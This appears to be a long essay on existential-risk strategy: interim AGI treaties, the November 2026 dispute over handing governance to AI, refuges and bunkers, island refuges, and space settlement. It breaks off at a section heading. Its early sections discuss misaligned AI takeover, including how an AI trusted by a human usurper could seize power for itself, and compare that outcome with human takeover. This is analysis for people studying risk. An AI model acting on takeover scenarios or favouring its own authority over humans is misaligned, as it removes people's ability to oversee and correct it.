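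MacAskill's draft treaty tries to solve this problem by making the first arrangement temporary. Its members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with temporary rules, which its members later renegotiated. But satellites never gave the United States enough power to ignore its partners, whereas a superintelligence might. A deadline is more credible if the AI is built to stop obeying the interim government when the deadline passes, and if other countries can verify this before the project becomes too powerful to resist.

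### Whether a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover

*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (Davidson, 2025) argues that a human dictator is not necessarily preferable to a misaligned AI just because the dictator is human. Humans evolved in conditions where selfishness and cruelty were often advantageous, while developers train AI to be honest and considerate and can monitor its behaviour much more closely than anyone can monitor a person's. Davidson thinks an AI of roughly human ability may therefore live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. Someone who seizes control of the world is also more likely than most people to be arrogant and to care little about others.

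One objection is that an AI that takes over the world is not typical either, because its training has failed, whereas a successful human takeover suggests that the AI did what its user wanted. Davidson accepts that an AI takeover would be evidence that the AI has bad values, but thinks it would mainly show that developers had failed to teach it not to deceive or harm people. The AI might still have learned some concern for others.

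A human ruler would probably also want some things that other people value, such as friendship, pleasure and beauty, whereas a misaligned AI might fill the universe with things that nobody would experience. On the other hand, a human ruler might be vindictive, while an AI with no interest in people would have no reason to punish them. An AI that was almost aligned might still cause suffering by mistake.

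Whether a human takeover is better than an AI takeover can depend on the chance of cruelty. Suppose a human takeover has a 20% chance of leading to a future worth 50, a 70% chance of one worth 5 and a 10% chance of a cruel one worth −50, for an expected value of 8.5. Suppose an AI takeover has a 10% chance of a future worth 50, an 89% chance of one worth 0 and a 1% chance of a cruel one worth −50, for an expected value of 4.5. The human takeover is then better. But if its chance of a cruel future rises to 20% and its chance of the mediocre one falls to 60%, its expected value drops to 3, and the AI takeover is better. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to be confident about the ranking.

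Preventing human coups would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover. A person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and secret plans, and would have few people to supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, it could then seize power for itself.

### The dispute of November 2026

People might also give AI power voluntarily. Mills (2026) reported in Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* cited people familiar with the company's internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

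Mills also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, Amodei had said of decisions critical to life and safety that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. In a 2024 essay he had described, as one possibility, an economy in which AI systems distributed resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in humans.

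Other AI leaders publicly opposed a handover, though they did not name Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Castro reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people working on AI safety, but that not all of them thought it would be good.

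Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He opposed letting AI govern but thought it could often be desirable for AI to complete a task alone, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the topic.

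Those remarks are compatible with his denial if performing tasks can be kept separate from governing. That is plausible for driving a car, but less so for setting interest rates or choosing military targets. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without any sudden takeover, as AI replaces human workers and decision-makers. Governments and companies would then depend less on people, so voting and consumer choice would have less influence. Each transfer of work or decisions to AI might make sense by itself, but people could end up unable to reverse them. A parliament that lets an AI manage hospitals still governs if it can dismiss the AI and has staff who could do the work, but not if the hospitals would collapse without the AI.

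Wang and Altman's position leaves a different gap, since a superintelligence that obeyed one company's chief executive would also be under human control. Amodei's requirement that AI remain subject to legitimate democratic processes would rule that out, but it leaves open whose democracy should decide. Non-Americans, who make up 96% of humanity, cannot vote in American elections.

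## Shelters and who would rebuild civilization

Most of the routes so far depend on stopping a catastrophe before it kills everyone. A refuge, such as a bunker or a remote island, is for the case where those routes all fail. It helps only if nearly everyone outside dies and the people inside survive, and those survivors would then decide how civilization begins again.

### How often a refuge would pay out

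Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, argues that a small refuge may be worth more than its size suggests. He starts from the observation that some disasters become rarer only slowly as they become deadlier. The chance of a war worse than severity s is roughly proportional to s^−0.41, so doubling the severity makes a war only about 25% rarer.

Nobody has data on disasters that kill almost everyone, so Hanson considers two guesses. If people differ little in their ability to survive, a disaster will leave either a large population or nobody, so a refuge is pointless. If they differ a lot, because some live in remote places or have large stores of food, each doubling of severity among the most severe disasters only halves the number of survivors. A disaster could then leave just fewer people than humanity needs to recover.

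Hanson sets the minimum number of survivors humanity needs to continue at 100 people living close together, since groups of about seventy seem to have colonized Polynesia and the New World. In an example based on war deaths, the yearly chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people is one in 500,000, and the chance of one that leaves nobody is less than one in three million. So in at least five sixths of the disasters that end in extinction, some people survive at first but are too few to continue. A refuge for 100 people could save humanity in many of those cases.

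Halving the number of people needed would cut the risk by about 25%. Hanson also says that reducing that number from 1,000 to 10, perhaps with a sperm bank, would be like making such disasters fifty times rarer, but the same formula gives a factor of only 6.6. The total risk in the example is small, about 0.02% per century, compared with Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential catastrophes.

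Beckstead (2015) is more sceptical in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, which sorts the proposed catastrophes by what a refuge could do about them.

| Kind of catastrophe | Examples | What a refuge could do |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Hostile AI, runaway nanotechnology | Nothing, because the people inside die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Nothing essential, because enough people survive anyway |
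| Very long-term environmental damage | Supernovae, climate change | Little, because the damage outlasts the stay |
| Intense destruction for a limited time | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | Possibly save the only survivors |
| Global food crisis | Asteroid impact, supervolcano, nuclear winter | Possibly protect a food supply from everyone else |
| Social collapse | The aftermath of a war or pandemic | Possibly keep one organized group together |

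Even in the last three cases, other people might survive without help. An American nuclear submarine usually has a crew of over 100 and can stay underwater for more than 90 days. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples know how to live without the rest of the world's technology. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, enough for 8,000 groups of Hanson's minimum size.

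Beckstead also objects to extending Hanson's curves too far. Rock breaks before it can store enough pressure for an earthquake much above magnitude 9.6, so an earthquake that kills most of humanity is physically impossible, rather than just rare. He concludes that money for refuges would probably do more good if spent on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or on ways to increase food production quickly in a crisis. This is a good reason not to make refuges the first priority, but it depends on how hard it is to kill people in remote places, and engineered pathogens may have changed that.

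### What it takes to stay alive inside

A refuge's most basic requirement is isolation. In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) propose that a refuge should ideally be completely independent of the Earth's surface, whether underground, underwater or in space. This would protect the occupants from both the disaster and desperate survivors. They would need to make their own food, perhaps by chemical synthesis, which uses less energy than growing plants under lamps, though the food may taste worse. An underground refuge would also overheat unless its builders ran pipes into the surrounding rock, found flowing groundwater or built it in ice.

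People must already be in a shelter when the disaster starts, because missiles arrive within minutes and an infection may spread before anyone notices. They must also be able to stay until the danger has passed. A cobalt bomb, which nobody is known to have built, would spread radioactive cobalt-60, half of which decays every 5.26 years. Many private shelters have enough food for about a year, after which 88% of the cobalt-60 would remain. It would take about 52 years to decay to a thousandth of the original amount.

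The genetic diversity of a shelter's population depends on its sex ratio as well as its size. By a standard formula in population genetics, 95 men and 5 women would preserve only about as much diversity as 19 people split evenly by sex. According to Beckstead, the American government first built Mount Weather, one of its emergency bunkers, as an all-male facility.

The occupants' skills would have to suit a tiny society. A hundred people could not run a power station or make spare parts, so Hanson suggests filling a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. They could take turns inside and keep up their skills in a protected region the rest of the time.

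### Shelters against engineered pathogens

In 2015, Beckstead thought a pandemic would not reach isolated peoples without a special effort to infect them. Such an effort may now be easier. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, put the cost of synthesizing a pathogen at under $100,000 and note that AI models can outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, consider an airborne pathogen that multiplies in the environment, so that people could catch it without meeting anyone. They suggest fully sealed suits and a network of shelters with filtered air kept at higher pressure than the air outside, so that leaks blow outwards. They recommend building and testing prototypes because basic questions about performance remain open.

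Many biosecurity researchers worry about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might not recognize them. *The four pillars*, a plan for biodefence, warns that in the worst case they could kill people, animals and plants and spread worldwide within months, so even the most remote island would not be safe.

*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as $10,000* proposes an inflatable plastic room inside an existing building, with several air filters in a row. Suppose outside air contains ten million microbes per cubic metre, as in the worst dust storms, and four people need up to 100,000 cubic metres of air a year. The filters would then face up to a trillion microbes a year. To keep the chance of even one getting in at 1%, each microbe's chance of passing the filters would have to be no more than one in 100 trillion.

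In Cold War tests, filters for plutonium dust let through about one particle in a trillion on average and one in ten billion at worst, which would allow between one and a hundred microbes into the shelter each year. The designer, who has started a company to sell the shelters, expects to achieve the filtration needed, but nobody has shown that filters can do this for years in a real shelter. Leaving the shelter would be even more dangerous, because the best suit the designer found lets in about one particle in 50,000. A person wearing it outdoors in contaminated air would inhale roughly 170 microbes an hour.

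With six people in each shelter, the materials would cost less than $8,000 per person, which is cheap enough to protect thousands of people. But *The four pillars* points out that some would still have to go out for food, power and clean water, and that staying inside is not a long-term strategy. It also suggests helping people turn their homes into clean rooms with improvised filters. If that worked, far more people would survive and nobody would have to choose a small group of founders.

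### Islands that survive with their societies intact

An island can protect a whole society without putting anyone in a bunker. In *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states using nine measures of location, population, resources and society. According to ScienceAlert, they considered only UN-recognized states with more than 250,000 people and no land border or bridge to another country. Their 2021 update, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, used 14 indices and accounted for the early months of Covid-19. Scores run from 0 to 1.

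| | First ranking | 2021 update |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| New Zealand | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Iceland | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Covid-19 supports the general idea that islands can serve as refuges. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which islands had 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people and other places had 194. Refuges may not need to be surrounded by ocean, though. The Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes research that counts China and Western Australia as successful refuges during the first two years of the pandemic.

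Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on several kinds of catastrophe and found no place that could withstand every kind. Australia came out best, but its alliance with the United States could make it a nuclear target, and it depends on imported fuel and medicine. New Zealand is at risk from volcanoes and has little industry. Jehn and colleagues also warn that a small group of researchers has written many of the relevant papers and concentrated on these two countries, so other countries may be equally safe.

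### Who would be inside

During the Cold War, the United States built a secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, and gave it up after a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s. Private companies sell shelter spaces to people who can afford them, and one company, Vivos, had about 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned spaces in 2012. Taylor (2026), in *How to survive the apocalypse, according to the world's best doomsday preppers*, cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg is building a vast shelter in Hawaii with its own food and energy supplies. Switzerland instead built enough shelter space for its entire population.

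| Refuge | Who gets in | Who decides | What kind of society comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | Members of Congress | The government, in secret | A legislature with hardly anyone to represent |
| Private shelter | Paying customers and staff | The owner or company | A group with no agreed government |
| Swiss shelters | Nearly everyone in the country | Parliament, by law | A whole society with its courts and elections |
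| Island state | Whoever is there when the borders close | Geography and border officials | A whole society with working farms and some industry |

The social order among a bunker's occupants might not last. Hanson notes that people cooperate partly because they expect to need each other's goodwill later, and a severe crisis weakens that motive. A rich owner's money would be worthless, so the guards would have little reason to obey. Members of Congress would have a better claim to authority, though the voters who elected them would be dead.

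Swiss shelters and islands avoid much of this problem because they preserve whole communities, including people who can object to their leaders. They still leave out most of humanity. *The four pillars* estimates that Swiss and Finnish shelters together would cover about 0.2% of the world's population. Swiss shelters also cannot support a long stay, since Beckstead reports that they hold about four and a half months of food.

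### Whether the founders' values would last

In genetics, a founder effect occurs when a small group starts a new population and carries only part of the original genetic variety. Beliefs and customs can disappear in the same way. If 1% of humanity holds a view, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 people chosen at random holds it. Real founders would be much less varied than a random sample, because they might all come from one army, company or country.

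A shelter's command structure could matter as much as its occupants' beliefs. Whoever controls a bunker's food and door has nearly complete power over everyone else inside. Children who grew up under that rule would know no other form of government and might keep it after the door opened. No outside society would remain to show them a better one. Caplan saw the same danger in a totalitarian world government.

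The main counterargument is that rebuilding would take too long for the survivors' founding values to matter. Hanson thinks 100 survivors would need up to 20,000 years to regain today's level of population and productivity. If each 25-year generation had a 2% chance of abandoning a founding value, that value would have an 85% chance of lasting 200 years but only about one chance in ten million of lasting 20,000.

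This argument is persuasive for a bunker whose occupants have to start again as hunter-gatherers. It is much weaker for Australia, which might restore its industry within decades and then influence every other group of survivors. An advanced refuge might also preserve its founders' values with the technologies for lock-in. The founders most likely to shape the far future are therefore the ones who keep the most technology, rather than the smallest groups.

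A founding value can also last a long time without technology if nobody challenges it. The Moriori, who settled the Chatham Islands east of New Zealand, kept a law against killing for centuries. In 1835, Māori invaders who did not share that law arrived and killed or enslaved them. Scattered groups of survivors of a catastrophe would probably also meet and compete, so the values that spread might be those that helped groups win, whatever their founders believed.

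### Whether a second civilization would be better or worse

If the old values did fade, humanity would in effect get a new set at random, which might be worse. MacAskill thinks civilization would probably recover even if 99% of people died, but he argues that the abolition of slavery was not an inevitable result of economic progress, so a second industrial society might keep slaves. Jehn and colleagues add that societies tend to become more authoritarian during and after crises.

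On the other hand, the places most likely to survive may be better governed than average. Jehn and colleagues found that democracy, low inequality and trust helped in every kind of catastrophe they examined. If survivors came mainly from such places and recovered quickly, they might start with better institutions than the world has now. They might also be more careful with dangerous technology, though the memory of the disaster could fade long before they reinvented that technology.

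Recovery is uncertain. MacAskill worries that people have already burned much of the easily mined coal, which would make a second industrial revolution harder. Hanson expects this to matter little, because past growth does not seem to have depended much on natural resources. Beckstead cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that advanced technology required a particular scientific culture and might never have arisen without it. If so, isolated peoples could keep the species alive without ever rebuilding industry, and counting survivors would understate the value of a well-stocked refuge.

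Suppose survivors have an 80% chance of rebuilding an advanced civilization, which then faces the same one in six risk that Ord estimates for ours. If the new civilization's values were as good as ours, surviving through a refuge would be worth about two thirds as much as getting safely through this century without a collapse. If its values made its future half as good, the figure would be about one third.

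A long recovery could also weaken the selection effect. In the earlier example, a rescued world was probably badly run, so its future was worth only 1.9% of the best feasible one. After 20,000 years of rebuilding, the old misgovernment might no longer be evidence about the new civilization, whose future could be worth the average of 10%, or 6.7% after allowing for the two risks above. But if the first civilization failed because of human nature, as in Trammell's violent hypothesis, the second would have the same fault. Prevention also saves billions of lives and leaves people free to reform the existing world.

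### Choosing the occupants, and the risks they might take

A lottery would give everyone an equal chance of a place and would bring in a wider range of views than a list of officials, but it could leave out essential skills. If one adult in 300 is a doctor, 100 people chosen at random have a 72% chance of including none. A compromise would be to reserve some places for necessary skills, balance the sexes and draw lots within each group, which would be fairer than choosing by rank. Candidates would have to agree to years of isolation, but children born inside could not have agreed to it.

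Island refuges raise a different question of consent. Boyd and Wilson leave open how islanders would feel about the world choosing their country as a refuge. Islanders might welcome money for food stores and hospitals but object if it came with a duty to admit selected foreigners. If they closed their borders completely, they alone would decide who continued human history.

A refuge might also make a catastrophe more likely. Leaders who expect to survive a war have less to lose by risking one, while the people outside bear most of the danger. According to Scharfman and Strahle, the Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its own population alongside its germ weapons. A refuge that would save humanity in 10% of the catastrophes that would otherwise cause extinction would still increase the risk of extinction if it made such catastrophes more than about 11% more likely.

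There is little direct evidence that bunkers make leaders reckless. Most leaders who survived a nuclear war in a bunker would still lose their country and nearly everyone they knew. A bunker can also make nuclear war less likely, because a president who expects to survive a first strike has less reason to launch missiles on an uncertain warning. The risk of recklessness is greatest when leaders have protection that the public lacks. Shelters for everyone would remove that difference within a country, but a rival might mistake them for preparations to attack.

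## Space settlement and its effects on conflict and values

Many people think of space as humanity's best insurance against catastrophe because a settlement on the Moon or Mars, unlike a bunker or a remote island, would be away from Earth. In 2001 the physicist Stephen Hawking, worried about biological weapons, doubted that humanity would survive another thousand years unless it spread into space. According to Nautilus, he later suggested that a hundred years might be the limit. The magazine also quotes Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, on "making life multiplanetary" in case "something catastrophic were to happen".

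In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) sets out the argument that settling space would make a single disaster much less likely to reach everybody. A catastrophe can end humanity only if it reaches every group of people. Groups on different worlds would be largely independent, because a disaster on one world need not cause a disaster on another.

Ord accepts this for only some dangers. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum reply to Thorstad, quotes a passage in which Ord says that disease, war, tyranny and the lock-in of bad values are somewhat more likely to strike one planet if they have struck another. He thinks a hostile AI or vacuum collapse would probably affect every planet. Vacuum collapse is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

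### What a settlement has to achieve

A space settlement can protect humanity from extinction only if it can survive without supplies from Earth. If it would run out of spare parts a year after the last cargo ship, it would only delay extinction by a year. Gottlieb's *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* cites an estimate that a lasting colony needs about 5,000 people, fifty times Hanson's minimum for a refuge on Earth. Nobody knows whether people can reliably have children in Martian gravity, which is 38% as strong as Earth's. Gottlieb suggests that spinning stations in orbit could provide normal gravity for having children. Settlers would also need machinery to breathe, so they could not fall back on hunting and simple farming.

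Partial independence might be enough to survive some disasters. A commenter on *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that settlers who outlasted a nuclear winter or a pandemic could return to Earth if they had ships they could launch and land without help.

The philosopher Ian Stoner objects that simpler measures could handle most of the dangers that Mars would protect against. He writes that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs because "they lacked blankets", not because they lacked a space programme. Gottlieb replies that asteroid defences stop only asteroids, while distance also protects against pandemics and against a nuclear war that stays on Earth. This is a good reply about pandemics, but Earth would still have breathable air and normal gravity even after an asteroid impact, so a well-stocked shelter would probably be a cheaper precaution.

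In late 2026 nobody is close to building a self-sufficient settlement in space. NASA (2026) plans to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 on Artemis III to test systems for later Moon landings. The first crewed landing since 1972 should follow in 2028 on Artemis IV, according to *NASA's Artemis III Lander Test Will be a "Dress Rehearsal"* (Williams, 2026). *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions* (Beckinger, 2026) describes the agency's longer-term aim as a lasting presence on the Moon, which is much less than independence from Earth.

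SpaceX has larger ambitions but keeps changing its dates. In July 2026 Musk hoped to take tens of thousands of people to a Moon base within ten years. He admitted the figure was outrageous, since only about a dozen people have ever been to the Moon, as Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体, in *马斯克绘太空蓝图*, reported that he expected the Moon city to support itself and wanted people on Mars within five years. By December he was predicting only an uncrewed Mars landing in five or six years, according to IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026). SpaceX also plans to build satellite factories on the Moon, as Kovac reports in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, but a base that makes its money from satellites has little commercial reason to make its own medicines.

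### How much a second world would help

A simple model shows what the insurance is worth. Let c be the chance, over some period, of a disaster that reaches every settlement. Let p be the chance that something else destroys any one settlement, independently of the others. Humanity dies out if the shared disaster happens, or if it doesn't but all n settlements perish separately:

total risk = c + (1 − c)p^n

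The table uses invented figures, with p at 10% throughout and Earth counted as one of the worlds.

| Self-sufficient worlds | c | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 14.5% |
| Two | 5% | 6.0% |
| Three | 5% | 5.1% |
| Two, with some added conflict | 10% | 10.9% |
| Two, with more conflict | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Two, with severe conflict | 20% | 20.8% |

The second world provides nearly all the benefit, but it increases the total risk if it brings enough conflict to raise c above about 13.6%. A third world removes less than one more percentage point of risk but creates two more pairs of possible enemies. If every pair of worlds added one percentage point to c, the total risk would be 6.9% with two worlds and 8.1% with three.

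If a settlement is unlikely to succeed, a much smaller increase in conflict is enough to outweigh its expected benefit. Gottlieb uses 30% as a conservative estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success. If the second world had only that chance of becoming self-sufficient, trying to settle it would lower the expected risk from 14.5% to about 11.9%, and the attempt would do more harm than good if it raised c above about 7.8%.

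A war counts toward c only if it kills everyone everywhere. A war in which Mars destroyed Earth and survived would raise p instead. With two worlds and c at 5%, p could rise from 10% to almost 32% before the total risk of extinction returned to 14.5%. But people on Earth would be much worse off, because their own chance of destruction would have more than doubled.

Hostile AI probably belongs in c, at least within the solar system. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that an AI spreading by radio needs someone to receive it, and that some settlements would cut off contact to protect themselves. A commenter replies that an AI could send armed probes, which are easier to send than colonists, and that spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. The post's author doubts that an AI would bother to pursue isolated settlers. But if it wanted all available matter for computers,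 it would have the same reason to take Pluto as Earth. Distance would help more against a pathogen, since a quarantine could last longer than the journey.

### Why Deudney expects more violence

Deudney, who proposed dividing control over nuclear weapons on Earth, makes the main case against settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). He supports using satellites to monitor treaties and protect the planet. But he would postpone settlement for at least several centuries, according to The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*. Gottlieb summarizes six dangers that Deudney thinks settlement would create or worsen:

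- Worlds would have new reasons and new means to fight each other.
- People could turn natural hazards, such as asteroids, into weapons.
- Settlers might abandon restrictions on dangerous technologies that people on Earth had accepted.
- Totalitarian rule would become more likely.
- Separated populations might become so different in body and belief that they regarded each other as aliens.
- The technology needed for settlement might bring dangers that nobody has yet imagined.

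Deudney compares the future solar system to the islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". He argues that beams from powerful lasers might cross the inner solar system in about the time missiles now take to cross the Earth. The forum post replies that weapons take longer to arrive from far away, which gives the target time to prepare, and that distant societies, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have less to fight about. This reply is stronger for isolated settlements than for the ones companies are planning, which would trade with Earth and might quarrel over mines, debts or independence.

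Deudney's argument about despotism follows from his case for a world federation, which depended on the federation having no foreign enemies. If Mars became independent, Earth's government would again have a possible enemy, and rulers on each side could use the other as a reason to concentrate power. A federation could admit settlements as members from the beginning, but Deudney considers this impractical.

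Gottlieb sees little reason to blame settlement for dangers that could arise without it. People may alter their bodies with technology whether or not they leave Earth, and they will probably build advanced AI before they have large settlements. Research stations far from Earth might even make some experiments safer. If pressed, Gottlieb says humanity should settle space, but he is not very confident. He also notes that the insurance argument does not require anyone to start now, so his disagreement with Deudney is partly about timing.

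#### The deflection dilemma

Carl Sagan and the astronomer Steven Ostro warned in the 1990s that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. A traditional estimate puts the natural risk of an extinction-level impact at about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. Even a perfect defence would therefore increase the risk of extinction if the chance of somebody using it to kill everyone were more than one in a million per century.

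Using a large asteroid as a weapon would be difficult. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres wide. The one that killed the dinosaurs was probably about 10 kilometres wide, so at the same density it would have had roughly 240,000 times the mass. An attacker would probably need years to redirect an asteroid that size, and others might notice in advance. Smaller asteroids could still destroy cities.

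Settlement could both increase and reduce this danger. While everyone lives on Earth, aiming a giant asteroid at it is suicide, whereas settlers elsewhere could survive the attack. But Gottlieb points out that defenders based around the solar system could reach more asteroids, and reach them sooner. Joint control of deflection equipment would make it harder to misuse, just as Deudney's federation would make nuclear weapons harder to misuse.

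### Whether distant species could keep the peace

In Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres extends the argument to space settlement. Torres argues that populations on different worlds would evolve apart and use technology to change themselves further. Their languages and moral views would diverge until some species doubted that others could feel pain. None could trust the rest, so each would arm itself, and its neighbours would see those weapons as a threat.

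People on Earth escape this spiral partly by submitting to a government that can punish attackers. Torres thinks no government could do this across interstellar space. If the inhabitants of a planet 20 light-years away called for help, their message would take 20 years to arrive, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to reach them. Deterrence would fail too, because with so many species a victim might not know whom to punish. A peaceful species might then attack first because it feared what a neighbour would do later.

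Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) explains that Torres favours delaying settlement as long as possible to avoid the worst possible outcome. The blog post objects that Torres's premises show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. It also argues that isolation should reduce conflict, because worlds hundreds of light-years apart would not compete for the same resources.

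In his reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković accuses Torres of treating Mars like a distant galaxy, when messages to Mars take minutes. He argues that even delays of years between nearby stars would be comparable to those in ancient empires, especially if people lived much longer. He also doubts that some of the weapons Torres describes are feasible, because scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take at least as much energy as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy would release. He adds that if diversity is so dangerous, Torres's argument would also justify repressing it on Earth.

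Ćirković claims, more optimistically, that species no longer shaped by natural selection would lose their inherited aggression. This is doubtful, because competition could still favour whichever groups expanded fastest, even if they reproduced by copying software. But he is right about distance. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's analysis of past empires, which suggests that a government can hold together if messages take up to about three months to arrive and an army takes up to about six. Mars is roughly within those limits, though efficient launch opportunities come only about every two years. The nearest star, 4.2 light-years away, is far outside them. Torres's argument therefore gives us reason to worry about interstellar settlement but little reason to oppose a town on Mars.

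### Freedom to leave and control of the air

Settlement could protect free societies as well as lives. A totalitarian world government of the kind Caplan describes would have no free neighbours on Earth, but an independent Mars could be one. Settlement could also preserve ways of life that had disappeared on Earth, since some groups might leave for religious or moral reasons.

Distance that protects settlers from a tyrant on Earth also prevents anyone on Earth from enforcing peace among them. If a democratic government could police Mars, a dictator could conquer it. A settlement around another star would be much safer from Earth's rulers, but nobody could rescue its people from their own rulers. Few people could leave Earth in any case. Even if Elon Musk moved tens of thousands of people to the Moon, billions would stay behind, and whoever owned the rockets could decide who went.

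Life in a space settlement might be less free than life on Earth. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that the extreme conditions of space could encourage tyranny. Settlers could not leave and live off the land, so anyone who controlled their air and water would not need an army to threaten their lives. Controls on movement and work would also serve a safety purpose, because a saboteur could kill everyone by breaking a wall. Judged by the earlier checklist, such rule would be very hard to reverse, mainly because the danger would be permanent.

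Tony Milligan, whom Gottlieb cites, describes a dilemma in which a settlement may be too illiberal to be worth founding or too liberal to survive. Gottlieb concludes that people should not judge settlements by Earth's standards of freedom. That may be reasonable for a temporary base whose staff can go home, but it is less convincing for a settlement meant to carry on civilization. In the model, a second world saves humanity in about 8.6% of cases, and in all of them Earth has perished and only the settlement's institutions remain. If those institutions made the future half as valuable, the settlement would be worth half as much as insurance.

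Founders could reduce the danger before anyone moved in. Several air plants under separate control would make it harder for one person to cut off the supply, and stored air would give people time to resist. Strikes are a harder problem. The philosopher James Schwartz argues that workers who produce air may still be entitled to strike, because the duty to provide it belongs to the whole community. A settlement would then need enough trained replacements to keep producing air during a strike, and a group of 5,000 might struggle to provide them.

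### Early claims to space resources

Settlement could also determine who holds power on Earth. Only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth. A company or country that captured a millionth of the Sun's light would have roughly 2,000 times the energy Earth receives from the Sun. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists the allocation of space resources among the decisions that could become permanent this century.

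An early lead in space could last because industry there might build more industry. If two groups each doubled their equipment every year and one started five years earlier, it would always have 32 times as much as the other. If both kept growing until they had claimed everything within reach, the leader would end up with 97% of it. AI could make such a head start more valuable by speeding up construction, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists races to grab resources in space among the expected challenges.

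The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but countries disagree about who may own what a company extracts there. American law has recognized companies' ownership of the resources they extract since 2015. A company could therefore control a valuable site in practice without anyone legally owning the land.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi suggest an explicit temporary ban on settling or acquiring space resources. As with power over AI, countries may find it easier to agree on a fair division before anyone knows who will win. A ban would also give people time to decide whether unborn generations or digital minds should have a share.

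The main drawback of a ban is that it would delay the protection a second world offers. In the model, a second world lowers the risk of extinction by about 8.6 percentage points. If the model's figures cover a century, a ten-year delay would raise the risk by about 0.9 points, and it would be worthwhile if a better division made the surviving future at least about 1% more valuable. A ban in the near future would probably add less risk than that, because nobody is about to build a self-sufficient settlement.

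A narrower ban could have even smaller downsides. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims but let countries run research stations, and a similar agreement could allow bases on the Moon and Mars while postponing permanent claims. The space agreement would be harder to enforce than the Antarctic one, because activity in Antarctica has never given a country the means to overpower the other members. A country that secretly built self-expanding factories in the asteroid belt might soon be too strong to punish, so inspectors would have to monitor launches and find such factories while they were still small.

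## When survival could be worse than extinction

People who settled space would spread whatever way of life they took with them, even a cruel one. In the worst cases, humanity's survival could therefore do more harm than good.

A worse-than-extinction outcome is a future in which humanity survives but whose total value is negative, usually because it contains vast suffering. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, a free and comfortable civilization that wasted most of its opportunities might be worth 10. A permanent police state whose subjects still had friends, families and lives worth living might be worth 2. Both would be better than extinction. A regime that kept billions of people in torment forever might be worth −50, which would make it worse than extinction.

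A future can contain terrible suffering without being worse than extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines suffering risks as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and argues that they are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. If 99 of every 100 people in a civilization have a welfare of 1 and the other has a welfare of −50, the total per 100 people is 49, and a total utilitarian would be glad the civilization exists. Someone who counts suffering twice as heavily as happiness would get a total of −1 and wish it did not.

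### Three ways it could happen

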